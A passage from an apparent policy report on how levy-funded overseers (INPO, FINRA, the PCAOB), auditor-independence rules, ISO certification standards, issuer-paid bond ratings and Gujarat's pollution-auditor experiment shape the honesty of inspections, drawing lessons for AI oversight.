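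In the ten-factory example, suppose one member stores a chemical that could leak into the town's water and cause $5 million of harm without damaging any factory. The chance of a leak is 2% a year, and a better tank costing $10,000 a year would prevent it. The tank would save the town an average of $100,000 a year, ten times its cost. But the mutual's expected losses are the same with or without the tank, so even a strict fire inspector could leave it off the list of repairs. The mutual does have a reason to require sprinklers, because they protect the building as well as the workers.

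The law can turn some of this outside harm into a loss for members. If a court would make the factory pay for the polluted water, and the mutual insured its members against such claims, all ten would want the better tank, but only as far as the courts and the policy made them pay. If the policy covered $1 million per leak, the mutual would save $20,000 a year from the tank. It would insist on a tank costing $10,000 but not one costing $30,000, even though the more expensive tank would be well worth the money to the town. The mutual that insures American nuclear plants mainly covers damage to the plants and the cost of shutdowns, and other arrangements cover harm to the public.

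Claims by outsiders are also much slower and less certain than claims by members. When an insured factory burns, its owner can usually collect without proving that anyone was careless, and the other members soon bear the cost. Nearly eight years after the dam collapsed at Brumadinho, the families still have to prove in a foreign court that TÜV SÜD was at fault and that its declaration contributed to the deaths.

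## Levy-funded oversight by INPO, FINRA and the PCAOB

The mutual that insures America's nuclear plants relies on the separate Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to judge how well the plants' owners run them. Every operator pays INPO dues. In finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices stockbroking firms and collects fees from all of them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accountants who audit listed companies, and charges those companies fees. Brokers and auditors cannot switch to a more lenient overseer, whereas a shipowner who dislikes a surveyor's verdict can move to another classification society.

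None of the three is quite a certifier. INPO keeps its assessments from the public, FINRA licenses and disciplines firms, and the PCAOB checks the auditors who attest, which makes it closer to an accreditor.

### What makes an overseer resemble a utility

A utility-like overseer has a narrow remit and no investors, and it is funded by an industry-wide levy and supervised by a public authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, supervises FINRA and the PCAOB.

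| Feature | INPO | FINRA | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Safe and reliable running of nuclear plants | Broad: rules, exams, inspections, discipline and arbitration for brokers | Auditors of listed companies and of brokers |
| Who pays | Plant operators | Brokers | Mostly listed companies |
| Investors | None | None | None |
| Public authority above it | None directly | SEC approves its rules and hears appeals | SEC appoints its board and approves its rules and budget |

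The PCAOB fits the description best. INPO does not fully fit it because no agency approves its budget or chooses its directors, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the plants.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared American audit schemes and found that whether inspectors are public or private typically also determines whether the audited party pays. A levy allows a third arrangement, in which a private body carries out the inspections and no single client controls its funding. Listed companies' share of the PCAOB's levy for 2026 is $280.3 million (SEC, 2026). The PCAOB divides this roughly in proportion to market value, so a company with 1% of the listed companies' total market value pays about $2.8 million, whichever auditor it uses and whatever the inspectors find.

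### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and staff misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but the staff at Three Mile Island had not learned from that incident. A presidential commission told the industry to set its own standards, evaluate plants against them and share lessons from such incidents. The companies that ran nuclear plants founded INPO as a non-profit that December.

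Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. Dues depend largely on how many reactors a company runs, and executives from the member companies fill most of the board. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch control-room crews, follow maintenance jobs and interview managers, then report to the company's chief executive. INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and shares the ratings with the members' chief executives at a private annual meeting.

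INPO does not publish its ratings or reports. Operators argue that staff would admit fewer mistakes if newspapers might print them. The campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project tried to obtain INPO reports held by the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them. Secrecy may well make the reports franker, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether an evaluation was strict or lenient.

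INPO leaves lobbying to a separate trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought this separation important and cited INPO as a model for offshore drilling, where the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and lobbied for the oil companies.

The insurance mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets their premiums. The operators own NEIL, so they share the cost of each other's accidents, much as the ten factories did in the fire insurance example.

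NEIL mainly covers the operators' own losses, but the federal Price-Anderson Act makes them share some of the public's losses too. If claims from an accident exceed the plant's liability insurance, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. An accident in Ohio could therefore cost a company with ten reactors elsewhere more than $1.5 billion. The fire mutual had no comparable reason to protect the town's water.

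### Why INPO worked, and what it missed at Davis-Besse

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained INPO's influence in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Nuclear executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. A chief executive whose plant was rated poorly had to face other executives who knew about the rating and felt threatened by it. Many of INPO's early leaders came from the US Navy's reactor programme and brought its exacting habits.

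Rees also thought that INPO depended on the NRC to make its peer pressure work. His best example is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose owner had ignored INPO's criticisms for years. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors and other utilities how badly the company's management had failed, and the top two executives soon left.

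American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable after 1979, but not only because of INPO. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and operators lost a great deal of money whenever a reactor stood idle. The industry was also unusually suited to this kind of oversight because it had a few dozen companies using similar technology, most of them regional monopolies that did not compete for customers.

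In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, which was more than six inches thick. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the pressurised water at that spot. The acid had been leaking for years. Rust had repeatedly clogged filters inside the reactor building, and the owner, FirstEnergy, had restarted the reactor after earlier shutdowns with acid deposits still on the lid.

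INPO's evaluations in those years did not alert FirstEnergy to the damage. The NRC missed it too, and in late 2001 it let the company delay an inspection shutdown by about six weeks. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the cost to FirstEnergy had heavily influenced that decision. Every other operator had a strong interest in the hole being found, but could act only on what the plant's staff reported and visiting teams noticed.

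### How FINRA's predecessor came to own and sell Nasdaq

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned one of the markets it policed, whereas INPO never owned a power station. The NASD began in 1939 under a law that let brokers regulate themselves with SEC oversight. In 1971 it launched Nasdaq, an electronic share market on which its members traded.

In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that Nasdaq dealers almost never used odd eighths of a dollar when quoting most of the leading shares, although they could quote prices in eighths. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more. For an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at unchanged quotes, a 25-cent gap cost $250, while a 12.5-cent gap would have cost $125.

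The SEC reported in 1996 that many dealers had coordinated their quotes and that the NASD had failed to police them. It blamed the failure partly on the dealers' influence over the association. The NASD had no shareholders and every broker paid its fees, but it still protected the dealers at the expense of their customers.

The NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary in 1996. It began selling Nasdaq in 2000 and had sold its last shares by the end of 2006. The sale ended its financial interest in Nasdaq's success and gave it large reserves. UL's standards body, by contrast, still owns most of the certifier it floated.

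To form FINRA, the NASD merged in July 2007 with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokers. Firms that had answered to both now had one rulebook and one set of inspectors. The NASD paid each member firm $35,000 as an advance on the savings it expected from the merger. Members also approved a new board structure under which they no longer had an equal vote for every seat.

### FINRA's money and board

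Carlton Fields' *FINRA’s Sky Isn’t Falling (Just Yet)* describes FINRA as a private Delaware corporation registered as a self-regulatory organisation. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. These brokers pay fees based partly on their revenue, staff and trading. Stock exchanges also pay FINRA to watch their markets. FINRA has also used investment income and reserves, largely from the Nasdaq sale, to cover deficits.

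Fines could tempt a regulator to punish firms for the money. FINRA's policy is to keep fines out of its ordinary operating budget and spend them, with its board's approval, on purposes such as technology and education. It reports each year on how it used them. This reduces the temptation but doesn't entirely remove it, because paying for a computer system with fines frees fee income for other uses.

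Public governors, who have no material business ties to brokers, must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Of the ten industry governors, small firms elect three, medium-sized firms one and large firms three, and the board appoints the other three from particular branches of the business. The NASD's experience shows why a public majority is valuable, but public governors still depend on FINRA's staff and the industry governors for much of their knowledge of the trade.

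### Constitutional challenges to FINRA

FINRA's mix of private and governmental roles has become its main legal weakness, and some recent proposals for AI oversight that use it as a model could inherit the problem. A private club can discipline its members without a jury, and a government agency can punish people if it respects the Constitution. FINRA is a private body that disciplines firms under federal law, and its officials are not presidential appointees. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) argues that FINRA must either obey the rules for government bodies or accept much closer SEC supervision. The group cites Frank Black, a North Carolina broker who spent ten years contesting sanctions of a little over $70,000 before any court considered his case.

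The most advanced challenge came from Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA wanted to expel. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The court did not decide the larger question about FINRA's officials. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025, after the Justice Department argued that it came too early, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

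Alpine then lost in the trial court in April 2026, when Judge Beryl Howell held that FINRA was a private entity and dismissed the whole complaint, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She did not decide whether firms facing fines are entitled to a jury, ruling that they must take that claim directly to an appeals court, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports.

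Another appeal court has since shown some sympathy for that claim. It ruled against Eric Smith, a firm owner who said FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered, but it also raised doubts about trying such cases without a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). In July the court refused to rehear the case (Bantz, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*, 2026). A different broker asked the Supreme Court in October to consider FINRA's power to impose fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

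FINRA has therefore kept nearly all its powers so far. If a court required juries, FINRA could probably still write rules and inspect firms, but imposing fines would be much slower and more expensive.

### The PCAOB's statute, fee and inspections

American auditors largely policed each other until Enron and WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002. Both companies had published false accounts, and the same firm, Arthur Andersen, had audited them. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB as a non-profit corporation outside the government. The board enforces the Act's limits on consulting by auditors.

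The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, only two of whom may be certified public accountants. At first the SEC could remove them only for serious misconduct or failure to do their duty. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection because the SEC's commissioners were also protected from removal by the president, and two layers of protection put the board too far from his control. The Court left the PCAOB in place, but the SEC can now dismiss its members at will.

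The Act also gave the PCAOB an annual "accounting support fee". A company that refuses to pay may be unable to get a clean audit opinion, because PCAOB rules generally forbid its auditor to sign one while the fee is overdue. Audit firms pay comparatively little, so they cannot cut off their inspectors' funding by withholding money. The government still controls this income. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the SEC must approve both the budget and the fee each year, and the White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB even though the money comes from companies. The cuts held back $20.6 million for 2026, though the PCAOB normally gets such money back the following year.

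PCAOB inspectors visit firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. They pick a sample of mostly risky audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. In 39% of the audits reviewed in 2024, the auditor had signed the audit opinion without enough evidence, down from 46% in 2023. Because the samples favor risky audits, these rates overstate how common the problem is across all audits. The public reports describe the faults but do not name the clients, and criticism of a firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes them within a year.

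The sampling works only if auditors do not know which files the inspectors will open. In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had poor inspection results and hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Over the next two years he and others at KPMG obtained more lists of audits due for inspection, some from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at the firm. KPMG staff reviewed those files again before the inspectors arrived. The scheme was discovered inside KPMG in 2017. In 2019 the firm paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the scheme and charges that its auditors had cheated on training exams.

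The levy gave no protection here because KPMG influenced the inspectors through jobs, not fees. Similar pressure could arise wherever the inspected firms are also the best-paying employers of people with the right expertise.

### Attempts to abolish or shrink the PCAOB since 2025

In April 2025 Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee approved a plan to close the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC within a year. They attached it to the year's main tax and spending bill, which passed the House on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The bill would also have stopped the SEC from collecting the support fee. Flook reported in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* (2025) that the SEC had set aside at most $100 million to take over the work, about a quarter of the PCAOB's budget.

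The PCAOB survived because of Senate procedure. The Senate can pass budget bills by a simple majority, but the Byrd rule lets senators object to provisions that are not really about the budget. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian advised that the plan broke this rule, so it would need 60 votes out of 100, which its supporters did not have.

The SEC has since changed the PCAOB's leadership without a vote in Congress. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) appointed a new chairman and three other new members, leaving only one from the previous board. The chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY, one of the four largest audit firms. He retired in 2019, so he met the legal requirement that a chairman who is an accountant have been out of practice for five years. His background helps him understand audits, but it also means that the head of the industry's overseer comes from one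 of the main firms it inspects.

The SEC also approved a smaller budget and much lower pay for board members. According to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026), the chairman's salary was cut 52%, from $672,676 to roughly $323,000, and other members' salaries were cut 42%, from $546,891 to roughly $317,000. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had objected to the high salaries years earlier, and in *Statement on PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026) he presented the cuts as bringing pay closer to the standards of public service. The cuts may also make it harder to recruit people whom audit firms would pay far more.

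| Budget year | PCAOB budget | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $399.7m | |
| 2026 | $362.1m | −9% |
| 2027, awaiting SEC approval | $350m | −12% |

Comparing the PCAOB's 2025 and 2026 budgets overstates the immediate cut, since the board expected to spend less than its full 2025 budget. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* puts the 2026 total only 3.7% below estimated 2025 spending. The support fee fell by 18%, to $306.0 million.

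Changes to the board's rules and offices may have a greater effect. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). By late August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

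That month the SEC announced its own unit to pursue accountants and auditors, which Bracewell's *The SEC’s Mixed Message* (2026) describes. There is a practical case for giving the unit some of the PCAOB's work, because an appeal to the SEC automatically suspends a PCAOB penalty. The SEC can therefore sometimes stop misconduct sooner, as one board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*. But the unit also gives Congress a partial answer to the objection that nobody else could do the PCAOB's job.

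The PCAOB is still active. Its penalties against auditors halved in 2025 to $17.6 million, still above the average for 2020 to 2024, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units in November 2026. It also adopted a plan for 2026 to 2030 to detect poor audits faster and focus enforcement on misconduct that causes financial damage, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). In late 2026 the PCAOB still has its statute, its fee and its inspectors, but it has less money and a board that the present SEC chose.

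### Capture by payers and removal by politicians

Firms that pay a levy can still capture their overseer by acting together, and the NASD's failure over Nasdaq is the clearest case among these bodies. INPO looks the most vulnerable to capture, because the operators supply its money, directors and many of its inspectors, and keep its findings secret. But a lax inspection could cost those operators billions of dollars, which is INPO's best protection. Brokers who overcharged investors had no such reason to want the NASD to stop them.

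The usual remedy for capture is to put a public authority above the overseer. This worked reasonably well when the SEC forced the NASD to reform, but an authority that can correct an overseer can also weaken it. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, describes how the Federal Reserve resists political pressure. The president needs a good reason to remove its leaders, their terms are long and staggered, and it earns its own income. The PCAOB has staggered terms and a dedicated fee, but its members can be removed at any time and the SEC decides how much of the fee they may spend. Caputo also notes that American courts have become less willing to accept such protections.

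The two dangers can reinforce each other. If the House plan had passed, listed companies and brokers would have stopped paying a fee of about $375 million a year. That gave them a reason not to defend the board, though it does not show that they were behind the plan. Investors, who benefit from honest accounts, are far more numerous and harder to organise.

For a body created by statute, political weakening now looks like a more immediate threat than abolition. Abolishing the PCAOB would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, but a majority of the SEC's commissioners can change its leaders, budget and priorities. No government commission has that control over INPO, and no president can dismiss its board. But INPO's warnings had little effect at Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant, and presidents can change the NRC, as President Trump did in June 2025 when he dismissed one of its commissioners.

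## Bans on selling advice, and the effect of who pays

The accounting firms that the PCAOB inspects are partnerships whose partners share the profits. In 2002 Congress kept that arrangement and let listed companies continue to pay their own auditors, but it barred auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. International standards put similar limits on commercial certifiers. None of these rules changes who pays for the audit or certificate, and research on bond ratings and factory pollution suggests that this payment can bias verdicts even when the assessor sells the client nothing else.

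### Consulting income before Enron

Large accounting firms once earned most of their money from audits and tax work. GAO reported in 2003 how much of their revenue came from management consulting, such as advice on computer systems.

| Year | Average share of revenue from consulting | Range across firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 11% | 5% to 16% |
| 1998 | 45% | 34% to 70% |
| 2000 | about 30% | not given |

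The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule adopted in 2000, gives similar figures for a slightly different category of work, which grew from 13% of revenue in 1981 to about half in 1999. Between 1993 and 1999, income from this work grew by 26% a year, while audit income grew by 9% a year.

Much of the firms' consulting was for companies they did not audit. In 1999, only 4.6% of the largest firms' listed audit clients paid them more for consulting than for the audit. That share had roughly tripled in two years, which is partly why the SEC acted.

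The firms' own controls were not reassuring either. According to Consulting Magazine (2009), an SEC report found more than 8,000 breaches of share-ownership rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) after the 1998 merger that created it. Six of the eleven senior partners who oversaw the firm's independence programme were among the offenders. Many breaches were probably accidental, because the firm could not automatically check its partners' shares against the merged client list.

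Some commenters on the SEC's proposal wanted to ban auditors from selling any other services to audit clients. The SEC instead restricted particular services and required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for other work. Enron disclosed that for 2000 it had paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for everything else. Andersen broke up in 2002, after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice over its work for Enron.

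### The services that section 201 bans

Congress went further than the SEC in section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The text, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-204* (2002), makes it unlawful for an accounting firm to provide these services to a listed company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping and other work on the company's accounting records
- designing or installing financial information systems
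- valuations and opinions on whether the price of a deal is fair
- actuarial services
- internal audit work
- management or human resources functions
- broking, investment advice or investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

A ninth item lets the PCAOB add to the list. Several of the banned services would lead auditors to check their own work. A firm that valued a client's property portfolio, for instance, would be reluctant to tell shareholders a year later that its valuation was too high.

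Auditors may still sell their audit clients other services, including tax advice, if the audit committee of the client's board approves in advance. The Act waives advance approval for jobs that nobody recognised as non-audit work at the outset, if they total no more than 5% of what the client pays the auditor that year and the committee approves them before the audit ends. The PCAOB can also grant exemptions case by case. Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi observed that the SEC's rules for applying section 201 were less definite than the Act about what counts as a non-audit service.

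The ban has lasted. U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, in a version updated to February 2023, still includes section 201.

### Why consulting grew back

Three of the four firms that outlasted Andersen sold or spun off large consulting businesses. Ernst & Young, now EY, sold its consulting business to Cap Gemini, PwC sold its own to IBM, and KPMG's became a separate company called BearingPoint. Deloitte considered a sale but kept its consulting business.

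Section 201 cannot explain most of this. A critic of the SEC's proposal, writing for the Cato Institute, noted that three of the five largest firms had already announced plans to divest their consulting businesses when the SEC made the proposal in June 2000. They wanted the cash, and needed the SEC to relax its existing independence rules before they could sell. The SEC had also been pressing all five firms to sell.

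The firms could build new consulting businesses because section 201 covers only advice to audit clients. Suppose a steelmaker and a railway each pay $10 million for an audit and $8 million for the kinds of advice the section restricts. Before the ban, firm A does all the work for the steelmaker and firm B all the work for the railway. Afterwards the firms swap the advisory contracts.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
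|---|---|---|
| Firm A's income from the steelmaker | $18m | $10m |
| Firm A's income from the railway | nothing | $8m |
| Firm A's total income | $18m | $18m |
| Firm A's income from advice | $8m | $8m |

Under the ban, firm A risks losing $10 million instead of $18 million if it gives the steelmaker a bad audit opinion. But advice is as large a part of firm A's business as before. Its managers may still promote people who are good at selling, and they may treat the audit as a way to meet a company that could later switch auditors and buy their advice.

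The SEC said openly in 2000 that accounting firms could sell any service to companies they did not audit, so it is slightly unfair to call this a loophole. Each of the four largest firms now earns more from consulting than McKinsey or Boston Consulting Group earns in total, according to *Accounting Firms Taking Large Market Share of Consulting Contracts* by Plunkett Research, a market research company. By 2023, PwC's new advisory business brought in about two-fifths of its worldwide revenue.

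A ban limited to clients also makes it harder to change auditors. According to GAO, four firms audited companies that accounted for 99% of American listed companies' sales, and conflicts of interest and independence rules often left a large company with three or fewer eligible firms. If a multinational buys banned services from two of the four, it has to end its contract with one of them before it can hire that firm as its auditor.

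### EY's abandoned split and Britain's partial one

In September 2022 EY's leaders agreed to ask its partners to split the firm in two. One business would have kept most of the auditing, and the other would have taken most of the consulting and listed on the stock market. The consultants would have been free to sell to companies that EY audited, including some of the largest American technology companies. The ban on advising audit clients was therefore losing EY enough business to help make a split attractive. In April 2023 the leaders of EY's American firm withdrew their support, largely because they could not agree on how to divide the tax staff, and EY dropped the plan.

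Britain tried a milder form of separation. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, asked the four largest firms to separate their audit practices operationally by June 2024. The firms agreed without legislation. Each stayed whole but would publish separate results for its audit practice and create an audit board with a majority of independent members. Over time, the profits paid to audit partners should not exceed what the audit practice earns.

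Operational separation reduces consultants' influence on audit partners' careers and pay. It does not reduce the partners' dependence on audit fees, and may increase it. If audit partners can no longer share in consulting profits, losing a large audit client removes a larger share of the profits that fund their pay.

### How ISO standards restrict certifiers

The limits on companies that certify factories or management systems come mainly from standards published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Section 201 does not apply to these companies.

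ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of management systems, which are the procedures an organisation uses to control something such as quality, safety or information security. The 2015 edition bans certifiers from offering management system consultancy to anyone, including companies they do not certify. This is broader than section 201, because certifiers cannot get round it by advising each other's clients. The ban also covers the rest of the certifier's legal entity and any organisation it controls.

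The certifier's parent company may still own another company that sells this advice. The standard treats that as a serious threat to impartiality. One remedy it accepts is for the certifier to wait at least two years after the advice ends before certifying the client.

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products, has a narrower ban, which covers only work on the certified product. UL Solutions may therefore give other advice to manufacturers whose goods it certifies. A certifier must still manage any threat that such advice poses to its impartiality.

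Accreditation bodies enforce both standards. Their assessors visit the certifier's offices, read a sample of its files and watch its auditors at work. They can suspend or withdraw the accreditation, or limit it to certain kinds of work. A certifier whose customers need accredited certificates has good reason to comply, but in many markets an unaccredited certifier can go on trading. Assessors also see only a small part of a certifier's work, so they could easily miss an informal favour from a sister company.

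Certifiers pay the bodies that accredit them, so accreditation bodies have the same conflict of interest as certifiers paid by their clients. EU law partly addresses this by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body. That body must be non-profit, may not sell consultancy or own a certifier, and does not compete with its counterparts in other member states. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete for certifiers' business.

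The same rules now apply to certifiers of AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for these systems, including how an organisation assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out how certifiers must audit against it. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and adds further requirements, such as that auditors know about AI. A certifier accredited for this work therefore may not help any company set up its AI management system. The flat ban does not cover testing AI models for a fee, so the accreditation body would have to judge whether a particular testing contract threatened the certifier's impartiality. The auditors examine the organisation's procedures, so the certificate does not show that a given model is safe.

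### Bond ratings before and after Standard and Poor's charged issuers

A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies often rated the same bond while the issuer paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

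*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to test the effect of payment by comparing the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Because both agencies had rated the same bonds, a change in the economy or in a bond's quality should have affected both ratings.

When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This cut the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

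In the published version of the study, Jiang and colleagues (2012) found the rise only in bonds likely to bring S&P higher fees and in bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting default after they began to charge issuers, and it interprets the higher ratings as more informative. This is plausible if issuers gave the agencies information that subscribers could not. Such information might matter most for weaker bonds, but it is harder to see why it would matter most where the fees were high. S&P's switch to charging issuers clearly went with higher ratings, but bias may account for only part of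 the increase.

More recent evidence fits the less flattering explanation. Research summarised by the Review of Finance found that agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of security earned them the most. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from rating structured finance, such as bundles of mortgages, as from corporate bonds. By 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds and had become more optimistic about those instead.

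Having investors pay for ratings again would not guarantee neutrality, because an investor who already owns a bond gains if its rating goes up. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that investor-paid raters favour their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who might notice the bias.

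### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Researchers had a chance to change how environmental auditors were paid in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's most polluting factories had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. The safeguards looked strong on paper, since auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

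Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 as they were. The new system had four parts:

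- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

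Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look believable.

| Outcome | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of "compliant" readings over the engineers' figure, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
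| Particle readings reported at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in that range | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore removed most of the false reports. It also reduced pollution, which about six months after the last audits was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The improvement came mainly from cuts in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate figures. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system enlarge the estimate, which falls to 0.11 when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

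### Which of the changes in Gujarat worked

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show what central payment alone would have done. Some comparisons within the experiment help narrow down the explanation.

| Change | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None, because it began together with central payment and checks |
| Flat fee from a central pool | None, for the same reason |
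| Repeat readings | Tentative: auditors who had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system |
| Bonus for accuracy | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began |

The evidence on the bonus depends on timing. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell through the first year, probably because the plants were cleaning up. It rose abruptly at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. Duflo and colleagues found the jump under several assumptions about the underlying trend, though something else could have changed at the same time.

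Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where it was assigned and paid centrally. This rules out the idea that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. It also makes it unlikely that extra income alone made auditors more careful, since a firm could have spent that income on better work at all the plants it audited.

The researchers argue that each part depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, each auditor would want a reputation for leniency, even with a flat fee paid from a pool. If nobody checked the readings, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers, or take a bribe. A fee below the cost of the work would push even an assigned auditor to skip measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test the parts separately.

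Conditions in Gujarat also favoured the reform. Engineers could repeat a reading cheaply, and the regulator was willing to act on bad results. In the year before the study, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once. Two years may have been too short for auditors and the people checking them to learn to collude.

### The fee that a ban leaves in place

An ordinary audit fee of about $480 was enough, without any consulting income, to give the Gujarat auditors a reason to lie, because the plant could hire another auditor. S&P's ratings likewise rose when issuers began paying for them.

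As in the kettle example, a ban on side income removes only the pressure that side income creates. If section 201 had been in force in 2000, it would have stopped Andersen from earning much of the $27 million Enron paid for other work, but Andersen would still have had an audit worth $25 million a year to lose. Such a ban has no effect on a certifier with no side business. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality but still allows it.

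Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but Congress gave the job of hiring the auditor and setting the fee to the audit committee, which is made up of independent directors. This makes it harder for a chief executive to punish an auditor for an unwelcome opinion. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

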